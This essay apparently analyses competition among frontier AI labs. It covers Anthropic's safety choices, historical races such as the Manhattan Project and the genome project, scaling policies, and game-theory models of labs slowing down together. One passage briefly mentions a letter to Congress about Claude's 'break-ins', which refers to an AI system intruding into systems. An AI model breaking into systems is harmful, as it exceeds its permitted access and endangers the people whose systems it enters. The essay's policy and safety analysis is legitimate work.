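In October 2026, Amodei answered a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had listed nine things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its concern for safety. Amodei replied with nine choices that had cost the company money but made AI safer. Constantin (2026) reports the exchange in *I take responsibility*, and Mowshowitz goes through both lists.

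Amodei's most striking example is Mythos, Anthropic's most capable family of models. Anthropic had the models in February but held back their general release until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

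Besides Anthropic's biological safeguards, its support for SB 53 and its dispute with the Pentagon, he cited its detailed safety reports, its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control, its support for export controls on AI chips, and its recent contribution of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He also cited a June essay, covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), in which Amodei asked for mandatory testing for the most serious risks.

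Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these choices, and he doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks the company had to make several of them for other legitimate reasons, which the public could not always see.

These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic is willing to give things up for safety, but the race to the top also requires rivals to follow. In two cases they did the opposite. Amodei says that competitors sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it, so some customers are rewarding the less strict company. Mowshowitz says that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic itself loosened the biological safeguards on one public model in 2026 and narrowed its definition of a dangerous model.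 The definition used to cover AI that could "significantly help" someone make a novel weapon, and now covers AI that can replace scarce human experts.

Calvin's first four complaints are about speed. Anthropic has a team designing its own chips, has made deals for $500 billion of computing power, spends heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and says Claude now leads 26% of its AI development work. Amodei replied that these are ordinary business and predate his call to slow down. That reasonably answers a charge of hypocrisy, but ordinary business puts as much pressure on rivals as anything else does.

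The next two are about promises that Anthropic weakened. Amodei defended weakening them as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the company could have better handled the last three, which were its letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins, its draft AI bill, and a comment after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

Anthropic's record contradicts that comment. OpenAI and DeepMind published policies like Anthropic's in 2023 and 2024, even though OpenAI had stronger models than Anthropic for most of that time. Amodei concedes in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. A leader may have more influence, and Altman's quick response in September 2026 fits that idea, but two cases aren't enough to show how much difference leading makes.

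### From a private chatbot to first place

Anthropic's founders were speeding up AI before they founded Anthropic. At OpenAI, which others had founded to develop AI carefully, Amodei helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, and his group was among the first to recognise that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Much of the industry's later spending is based on that discovery.

Anthropic was more hesitant in 2022 and held back the first Claude. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was about six months. In March 2023 the company said it generally did not publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress in capabilities. It had begun to release Claude only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

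That reluctance did not last. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that its largest version, Opus, beat GPT-4 on most of the common benchmarks. Some people in AI safety complained that the company's leaders had given them the impression that it would stay close to the frontier without pushing it forward. Anthropic had never published such a promise, so the complaint depends on people's memories of private conversations.

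In September 2026, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The same month, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, although the company later announced a delay to its next model.

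Anthropic has therefore pushed the frontier forward, which its leaders once wanted to avoid, but it might have had little effect on anyone else's speed. The best evidence that it sped up the race would be a rival that changed its plans because of Anthropic.

### When one lab changed another's schedule

The clearest case comes from 2022, when Anthropic was holding Claude back. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's staff had heard rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders then told employees to launch one within weeks, which became ChatGPT. If the report is right, Anthropic helped start the rush without releasing anything, and OpenAI acted less independently than it seemed.

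The speedup was probably a matter of months. OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 and planned to release it early in 2023, so a popular chatbot would have arrived soon anyway. But a small speedup at one lab can spread to others. ChatGPT alarmed Google, whose managers declared a "code red" in December 2022 and announced a rival chatbot, Bard, the following February.

Labs without Anthropic's motive have also pushed rivals to move faster. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could reason almost as well as the best American ones, and Altman said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". In December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a code red at OpenAI and told staff to put improvements to ChatGPT ahead of other projects. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks.

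These cases show that releases speed up rivals, so ε is not zero. But they also show that OpenAI had several competitors. Without Anthropic, it would still have faced Google and DeepSeek, and it can bring a given release forward only once. Anthropic's effect on speed may be greatest in areas where it led, such as AI that writes software. Zarkesh's letter makes a similar charge about self-improving AI.

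Money can also explain much of the acceleration. Amodei told CFR that the cost of producing a model of a given intelligence was falling about fourfold each year, while spending on AI was rising about tenfold because smarter models are worth more. An industry with returns like that would grow quickly even if its companies didn't fear each other.

In the same interview he called Anthropic and OpenAI "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. The comparison is a poor experiment because each company affects the other. If OpenAI copies a good practice from Anthropic, the difference between them shrinks, and the practice appears to have had no effect. If Anthropic speeds up OpenAI, both look fast, and an observer may conclude that a fast race was inevitable.

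### A profit-seeker would have raced too

Even if Anthropic did speed up the race, this would not show that fear of its rivals was the reason. In the contest that somebody is sure to win, a lab's effort depends only on its stake, which is the profit it expects plus the loss it fears. Two labs that each expect a profit of 160 and fear nothing will spend 40 each, and so will two labs that each expect a profit of 100 and fear a loss of 60. An observer who saw only the spending could not tell which pair was afraid.

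In the timed race, the two kinds of lab behave differently unless a rival is close to success. The table uses the same running costs as before and a 5% discount rate.

| What the lab counts | Success rate, rival idle | Success rate, both labs alike | Success rate, rival about to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of 160 | 8.6% | 11.8% | 16% |
| Profit of 100, and a loss of 60 if the rival wins | 6.2% | 10.5% | 16% |

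The lab that fears its rival works less hard when it has no real competition. Frontier labs have had strong competitors since at least 2023, so nobody has seen how Anthropic would behave without one. The loss of 60 could also be commercial, as it would be if a rival's victory would bankrupt the company.

Giving up revenue is a more promising test, but it can mislead. The Mythos delay suggests that Anthropic cares about something besides money, such as preventing its own model from doing harm, but not necessarily about who wins. A lab that mainly feared a careless rival would win would be especially reluctant to give up several months of its lead. So the delay is evidence of caution and, if anything, slight evidence against an overriding wish to win.

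Anthropic's refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control is better evidence that it cares who wins, because it gives up money to avoid helping a particular group of rivals. But a company that wanted only profit might also refuse if it expected those customers to use Claude's answers to train competing models. Anthropic's support for regulation is just as ambiguous. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic. For example, a law requiring every lab to do the tests that Anthropic already does would raise its rivals' costs more than its own. Support for a power to block dangerous models is harder to explain as commercially motivated, since that power would probably apply first to the company with the most capable model.

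METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A lab that feared a faster race would keep such information secret, but so would a lab protecting its profits. Either way, the secrecy hinders the race to the top, because the public can't scrutinise the redacted evidence.

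A lab that stayed in the race while expecting to lose money over the whole of it would show that it cared about more than profit, since a purely commercial firm would quit. Losing money for some years doesn't show this, because technology companies often do so in the hope of large profits later, and investors have funded such losses at labs with every sort of founder. Anthropic has now had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf, and Basu reports that its leaked prospectus laid out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion. With prospects like those, a company that cared only about money would also stay in the race.

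Plans to go public are no better as a test. Karpf remarks that Amodei isn't worried enough to delay going public, while Altman said that OpenAI would delay until it could "make confident safety decisions". By this standard OpenAI would look more safety-motivated. But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may have cost it little.

The strongest evidence of a safety motive would be a lab that eased off when a careful rival took the lead. A company that wants profit loses the same amount whether the winner is careful or reckless. A lab that fears recklessness should compete less hard against a careful rival, and should also slow down as its rivals adopt better practices. If Anthropic's leaders believe their claim that other companies followed its example, they should have become less afraid of those companies since 2023. Anthropic has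 sped up instead. That doesn't prove the fear is insincere, because the possible profits and the dangers of the models have both grown enormously. But Amodei could make the fear more convincing as a motive by naming a rival that Anthropic would be content to follow.

Private records could settle more than any of these tests. Musk's lawsuit made public what he and Altman wrote about Google in 2015. If Anthropic's leaders discussed how a planned release would affect OpenAI's schedule, or whether to hold back because a careful competitor was ahead, those messages would be better evidence of their motive than their models' release dates.

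## What happened in earlier races joined to stop someone worse from winning?

People joined races to keep someone else from winning long before AI labs existed. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, because they feared that Germany would build one first. Half a century later, publicly funded biologists hurried to sequence the human genome because they feared that a company would control the data. These two cases were chosen because they resemble the AI race, so they can't establish a rule. But they are documented well enough to show what people feared, whether they were right, how much faster they worked, and whether they eased off once the fear had gone.

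### The fear of a German bomb

The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, dates the peak of American fear to mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. Compton had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own. The warning supported his case for speeding up his own work.

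The assumption was reasonable, because Germany had excellent physicists who understood in outline how to make a bomb, and until 1942 Germany and the United States had made similar progress. But that year the Germans decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. The Americans moved from research to production at about the same time, so they began racing just as Germany gave up. Their behaviour fits the prediction that effort rises with a rival's closeness, provided that what counts is how close they believed Germany was.

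It is less clear whether the Germans were afraid too. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, writes that German physicists increasingly worried about an American bomb, above all Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading scientist. But Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn's Copenhagen*, lists the lack of this fear among the reasons the German project failed. Both could be right if Heisenberg worried but the project's funders did not, because he could not have sped up the work without their money.

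### What the Allies knew by late 1944

By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that Germany's atomic bomb programme was making no real progress, because its agents could easily follow Heisenberg's movements and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) argues that Britain had good evidence earlier and failed to share it. By the summer of 1942, a Norwegian source had reported that heavy water, a material for reactors, was going to only two addresses in Germany. This suggested that the work was still experimental but didn't prove it, because Germany could have tried to make a uranium bomb without heavy water.

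General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, received the British assessment but did not rely on it. In January 1944 he agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but wrote that the Allies could not treat this as final until they had explained away reports of German uranium supplies and the early interest of German scientists. That standard was hard to meet, because a lack of evidence never quite proves that a secret project doesn't exist. The doubt was also useful to Groves, since it could justify almost anything he wanted the project to do.

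Other leaders became less worried that year. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was telling them that the country had been in a serious race at the beginning.

The clearest evidence came from Strasbourg, which Allied troops captured in late November 1944. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how the Alsos Mission, the project's intelligence team in Europe, searched the university there and the homes of its physicists. Ordinary letters and memos between colleagues showed that the Germans had not separated any useful amount of the uranium needed for a bomb. As late as August, they had only recently begun work on a reactor and were still some way from a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the Americans had achieved almost two years earlier. Samuel Goudsmit, the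 mission's chief scientist, judged that the Germans were about where the Americans had been in 1940.

Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime research, was convinced that Germany was not close to a bomb. When General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked whether the army should risk heavier casualties to end the war before Germany had one, Bush told him that Eisenhower could take another couple of years if he liked. In December 1944 an American agent, Moe Berg, attended a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol in his pocket and orders to kill him if a German bomb seemed close. Berg talked to Heisenberg and decided that it was not close.

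Groves still was not fully satisfied until the Allies had captured Germany's scientists and materials. In 2005, Karlsch and Walker's *New light on Hitler's bomb* presented controversial evidence that German physicists had built and tested a nuclear device. Wellerstein does not find Karlsch's main conclusion compelling, though he thinks the documents suggest that Alsos missed some things. Even so, by the end of 1944 the Allies had strong reasons to believe that they were racing alone.

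### One physicist leaves

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. He had joined to deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat was sure of Groves's meaning, though not of his exact words. He also came to think that if the Americans were taking so long with all their resources, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first.

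Rotblat wrote that once it was evident that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren, in *Retrospective*, Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for moral reasons after it became clear that the Germans would fail.

Security officers had accused him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. They dropped the accusation when he showed that much of their file was false, but insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. His official reason was worry about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore could not discuss his argument while deciding whether to stay, and the one resignation probably had little influence on them.

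Rotblat gathered several reasons why others had stayed from conversations before and long after he left the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work as their calculations predicted. Some colleagues believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed the project should have stopped, but feared a protest would damage their careers. He thought all these people were a minority, and most scientists were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work.

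Rotblat published this account four decades later, when he was known as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, and he did not count how many colleagues gave each reason. But people who stay in a project after losing their original motive would probably give reasons like these. One of them, saving lives in the Pacific, was a serious moral argument, and Rotblat did not dismiss it as an excuse.

### Why the project kept going

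The Manhattan Project did not slow down when the German threat ended. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the first test came in July. Wellerstein writes that the project's momentum was already "far too great" for news about Germany to change much by the time the Danish physicist Niels Bohr reached it. Bohr had escaped from Denmark in the autumn of 1943, a year before Strasbourg. No later project has gone from the decision to make a nuclear weapon to having one as quickly, and a delay of a few months would have meant that the war ended before a bomb was ready.

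In an interview on Web of Stories, a colleague of the physicist Richard Feynman recalls Feynman saying that the scientists were so caught up in making the bomb work that they hardly noticed when Germany's surrender removed the original reason for building it. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with what Rotblat heard about curiosity.

Momentum can also be rational. By late 1944 the project had paid for most of its factories, so finishing the bomb would cost much less than starting one. Someone who valued it half as much as before might still have chosen to finish. The stronger explanation is that the government never fully shared the scientists' motive. IEER's *Always the Target* cites fragmentary evidence that by May 1943, when the scientists were thinking almost entirely about Germany, senior planners already expected to use the bomb on Japanese forces, even though nobody feared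 a Japanese bomb. That June, Bush told President Roosevelt that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind.

By April 1945, Groves could justify the project without mentioning a German bomb. He wrote to Stimson that its purpose was to win the war sooner and with fewer American deaths, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons (Groves, 1945). Scientists' fear of a German bomb had helped start the project, but the government now valued it for other reasons.

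Fear of the Soviet Union also replaced fear of Germany. Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence day to day, had expected to close Alsos down once it was clear that Germany had made no progress, and Goudsmit told his wife that he might be home for Christmas. Instead, as Houghton shows, the government gave Alsos more people and equipment in early 1945 and assigned it to keep German uranium and scientists out of Soviet hands.

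Meanwhile, spies at Los Alamos were giving the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, about four years earlier than American experts had expected, although historians disagree about how much time the spying saved. A race against one feared rival had helped another, much as Musk feared that OpenAI's work would help China. One of the spies, Ted Hall, said late in life that he had wanted a balance of power. Wellerstein is suspicious of this explanation because it came so long afterwards, but if it is true, Hall too was acting on a fear of who would win.

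The hurry also made the work less safe, though the records are poor. Wellerstein describes the laboratory's attitude to radiation as cavalier and thinks the demands of war discouraged caution. Nobody seems to have carried out the long-term health studies that would show how much harm this did.

### A company enters the genome race

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA by 2005, for about $3 billion. American government agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, paid for most of it. In 1996 the main laboratories agreed to put new DNA sequences online within about a day, so that anyone could use them.

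In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for $200 million to $300 million. Venter suggested that the public project could work on the mouse instead. Its leaders cared who produced the human sequence, not only how soon it was done, because they feared that Celera would charge for access to the data and patent human genes. Leaving the race would have made both more likely.

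Within days the Wellcome Trust promised another £110 million over seven years to the Sanger Centre, its laboratory near Cambridge, bringing the Trust's total commitment to £205 million. The Sanger Centre would now sequence a third of the genome instead of a sixth. The Trust also said it was prepared to challenge patents based on DNA sequence alone. John Sulston, the centre's director, had asked for the increase before Venter's announcement, so the money was not entirely a response to Celera.

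The American agencies then brought their targets forward. They had not planned a separate rough draft, but now they promised one, leaving its gaps and errors to fix later.

| Plan | Rough draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1990 | None | 2005 |
| Revised plan, October 1998 | End of 2001 | End of 2003 |
| Revised plan, March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What happened | June 2000 | April 2003 |

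The March 1999 target came with $81.6 million from the National Institutes of Health for three American laboratories. Total American government spending on the project rose 19%, from about $304 million in the 1998 financial year to $361 million in 2000. On 26 June 2000, Venter and Francis Collins, the leader of the public project, announced their drafts together at the White House with President Clinton.

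### Did it matter who finished first?

The fear about access was partly right. Venter had promised to release Celera's data every three months. But when Celera published its draft in February 2001, it kept the sequence on its own website. Academics could download limited amounts if they agreed not to pass them on, and companies had to negotiate a licence. Celera's control over a gene ended once the public project sequenced it too and put it online, which took at most about two years.

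The economist Heidi Williams used this accident of timing in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013) to measure how much harm the restrictions did. Of almost 28,000 known genes, Celera had for a while held 1,682 that the public project had not yet sequenced. Williams compared these with genes that had been free from the start, counting later scientific papers that linked each gene to a disease or other trait and checking whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test based on it.

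The public laboratories may have sequenced the most interesting genes first, leaving Celera with genes that would have attracted less research anyway. To address this, Williams also followed the same genes over time to see whether research increased when Celera lost control of them, and compared Celera genes freed in 2002 with those freed in 2003. Her comparisons suggest that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%, an effect that lasted after the restrictions ended.

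This is unusually good evidence that the winner's identity mattered. But Celera held only about 6% of the genes. If those genes would otherwise have attracted an average amount of research, the loss was between 1% and 2% of the total, and less if some scientists moved to free genes instead. The harm might have been much larger if the public project had taken Venter's advice and left the human genome to Celera. How large can't be inferred from Williams's estimate, because scientists would then have had no free genes to move to. The estimate also compares Celera's control with free access to the same genes at the same time, but without Celera, scientists might have had to wait longer for those genes.

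The fear of patents has less support. By late 1999, Celera had filed preliminary patent applications on about 6,500 whole or partial genes, far more than the 100 to 300 patents Venter had first said it would seek. But Bhaven Sampat and Williams found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019) that human gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research. The public scientists were right that Celera would try to patent genes, but they probably overestimated the harm the patents would do.

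### What the hurry cost and gained

The public draft was very rough. When the consortium described its finished sequence in 2004, it acknowledged that the draft had left out about 10% of the part of the genome that contains most genes. The draft also had about 150,000 gaps, compared with 341 in the finished version, and the order of many pieces was uncertain. The consortium had no assembled draft until 22 June, four days before the White House announcement. James Kent, a graduate student in California, had spent about a month writing the program that put the pieces together.

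Accepting this roughness gave scientists a usable draft about 18 months ahead of the target set in October 1998, and a finished sequence more than two years ahead of the original target. It is uncertain how much of that time they owed to Celera. Sequencing machines got faster in the same years, and Sulston and his American colleague Robert Waterston had proposed a faster, rougher approach back in 1994. But the funders adopted that approach only after they had a rival, so the competition probably saved at least a few months.

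The public genome project kept up its effort after Celera stopped being a threat. Venter left Celera in January 2002 as the company turned from selling data to developing drugs, yet American spending on the public project reached $437 million in 2003. A complete and accurate genome was worth having whoever else was in the race, and the project had set out to produce one in 1990, so the continued spending doesn't show that the fear of Celera was insincere. The physicists who joined the atomic bomb project only to deter Hitler had no such separate reason to finish it.

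Losing or hurrying was also less harmful in the genome race than it would be in a race for a decisive technology. The public project could undo much of Celera's lead by sequencing the same genes a year or two later, so coming second still did a lot of good. Neither side could cause a catastrophe by hurrying. The consortium was able to publish a draft with 150,000 gaps and then spend three years filling them because the draft did no lasting harm.

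## What would let labs with this motive slow down?

In the timed race, fear of Birch gave Alder an extra reason to hurry, equal to the yearly chance that Birch wins multiplied by the harm Alder expects if it does. Alder can slow down if it comes to trust Birch, which lowers the expected harm, or if Birch falls far behind, which lowers Birch's chance of winning. If both labs slow down together, each is less likely to win in any given year, so each has less to fear from the other.

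Even complete trust would not end the race, because the labs would still want the profit. In the worked example with a 5% discount rate, two labs that feared each other took 4.8 years on average to produce a winner, and two that wanted only profit took 6.5 years. To slow down further, labs would also need a way to restrain the profit motive.

### A promise to help the winner

A lab that cares who wins might stop racing if it trusted the rival likely to win, and OpenAI made a promise of this kind in its April 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the other project has a better-than-even chance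 of success within two years.

Helping another careful lab matters as much as stopping. In the earlier three-lab contest, Alder and Cedar were careful and half trusted each other, and Birch won 43% of the time. If Alder only stops, Cedar faces Birch alone, and Birch's chance of winning rises to 50%. If Alder instead uses its people and money to help Cedar, and the two spend as one team that counts what both labs would gain, Birch's chance falls to 40%.

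But assisting is also the legally risky part, because American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade. Felstead explains that a lab may be acting alone if it only stops competing, but presumably needs a rival's consent to help that rival. A court might then see two competitors agreeing to limit what they produce.

OpenAI has never announced that it was acting on the promise. Felstead points out that the charter defines neither a value-aligned project nor what counts as close to AGI, so it would be hard to show that OpenAI had broken the promise. OpenAI probably came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when the directors who had just removed Altman discussed a merger with Anthropic. Those talks began because of the crisis over Altman, not because Anthropic was close to AGI, and they ended without a deal.

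OpenAI's promise also depends on one project being clearly ahead. In November 2026, Anthropic's best model ranked first and OpenAI's second, so each company could reasonably think that it was the one that deserved help. To make the promise usable, OpenAI would have to say which practices count as safety-conscious and let an outsider judge whether a rival follows them. It would also have to deal with its investors, who would lose a great deal if it kept the promise. OpenAI made the promise as a nonprofit, a year before it created its for-profit arm.

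### Pausing only when rivals are behind

In its first responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, it would stop training more powerful ones until the safeguards were adequate. This promise did not normally depend on what its competitors did. A revision in October 2024 widened the exceptions. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to act.

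Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped Anthropic's promise to pause even if other labs didn't. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. *Time* reported that the company promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

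Anthropic said it made the change because tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, governments had done little, and the strictest security measures would probably need a government's help. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone if competitors were "blazing ahead".

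The last argument is clearly an example of caring who wins. It has some force, because a promise that Anthropic would not have kept under pressure was worth little. But rivals could once expect Anthropic to stop at a dangerous point wherever it stood in the race, and now they can expect that only if it is ahead of them, so they have less reason to hold back.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed and say publicly that it is making an adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

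Outsiders could check OpenAI's condition fairly easily, because it depends on a product that a rival has released. Anthropic's condition depends on what its leaders believe about the race, and to test that belief, an evaluator would need to know how strong several companies' unreleased models are. Both rules let a lab be less careful when a rival is careless, and neither requires anyone to stop when the leading labs are level.

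### Two firms and a safety threshold

Labs may also be able to slow down together without trusting one another. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that want only profit would do this without a government forcing them to.

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or of society's preparations, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The danger never falls, and may rise, as that firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain dangerous until the threshold catches up.

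A firm's profit grows at rate α when it races and shrinks at rate β when its rival does, where α is larger than β. Take the simplest case, in which the risk of disaster is λ a year whenever the leading firm is above the threshold. If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β until a disaster. If both keep level with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but no disaster happens. Pacing together is better for both firms if

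λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

That is not enough to make them do it. A firm that is ahead of a determined racer gives up growth of (1 − g)α by slowing down, because its rival's capability keeps rising either way. It gains by slowing for a while only if

λ > (1 − g)α.

Pacing can't last below the first limit, and the firms will never both race above the second. Between the two limits, either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

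Suppose a year of racing multiplies a firm's profit by about 2.7 and cuts its rival's by 55% (α = 1, β = 0.8), safety advances at half the top speed, and the discount rate is 25%. The two limits are then 10% and 50% a year. In the table, the firms start level with each other and with the threshold, and values are in years of current profit. The last column comes from a version of the model in which firms can hide their progress.

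| Yearly risk above the threshold | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can last | Longest secrecy that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing | None |
| 12% | 5.9 | 6.7 | Either | 4 months |
| 20% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Either | 18 months |
| 60% | 1.5 | 6.7 | Pacing | Any length |

At a risk of 20%, both firms would be far better off if both paced, yet they may still race. Neither can secure the better outcome on its own, because it depends on how the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat can sustain pacing in this middle range of risk. Both firms pace as long as neither has raced, and if either starts racing, both race forever.

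The threat works only if a firm can tell that its rival is cheating. In the version with secrecy, each firm sees its rival's models only after a fixed delay, when the rival releases them. A firm can race during that delay and build a lead that its rival can't undo. At a risk of 12%, a firm would cheat if it could hide its progress for more than about four months. Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos models for roughly that long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the labs could help by revealing progress before release.

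When one firm in the model is ahead, pacing begins with the leader giving up its lead by slowing down while the follower races to catch up. Both firms then choose safety and stay level. Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads resembles the first step, but it may not cover the second, because neither lab may think of itself as the leader once they are level.

The model has two firms and assumes that safety research advances by itself. Real labs can move staff from capabilities to safety and raise the threshold faster. That should help them slow down, since Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing. They find that greater patience favours it too.

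### What the motive adds

Unlike these firms, a safety-motivated lab fears a disaster for reasons beyond its own profits and wants to be ahead of less careful rivals. Extending the model to include both concerns shows that they can conflict.

Fear of a shared disaster makes it easier for labs to slow down. In the example, suppose each lab counts a disaster as an extra loss worth ten years of its current profits, whichever lab causes it. Pacing together then becomes better than racing together once the risk of disaster reaches 4% a year, instead of 10%.

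If the labs don't have that fear, but each values being ahead more and minds being behind more by the same amount, then in the model α rises from 1 to 1.5 and β from 0.8 to 1.3. The difference between them is unchanged, so pacing still becomes the better outcome at a risk of 10%. But a leader gives up more by slowing down, so racing can last until the risk reaches 75% a year instead of 50%. The labs can also tolerate less secrecy. At a risk of 20%, the longest delay that pacing survives falls from 18 months to 10, and at 12% from four months to just over two.

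A lab that cares who leads is also badly suited to slowing down first, because it would have to let its rival catch up. If the lab thinks its rival is careless, the rival catching up looks like the outcome the lab was founded to prevent.

The motive helps in one way, because an agreement that slows both labs also holds back the feared rival. If Alder and Birch each feared the other's progress but put no extra value on their own lead, only β would rise, and pacing would become worthwhile at a lower level of risk than before. So the harm comes mainly from wanting to be in front. A lab that would be just as happy with nobody in front should welcome a joint slowdown.

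Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find something similar for two states choosing whether to race to superintelligence or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The less the winner gains over the loser, the less severe a catastrophe has to seem for a mutual pause to be stable. They count hostility between the states as part of that gain. In one of their four cases, the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A lab that promises to pause only when it leads could be overtaken in the same way.

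### From a statement to a delay

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the year's first large public appeal for a joint slowdown. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, and said that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei, Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

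Signing the statement committed nobody to slow down. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge is useful in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a lab's choice depends on what it expects other labs to do.

In September, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Each company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but he now thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly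 reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh.

OpenAI then proposed something for the labs to limit. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published OpenAI's perplexity losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a step Zarkesh saw as an act of good faith. These losses measure progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and a lower loss means a model predicts text better. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

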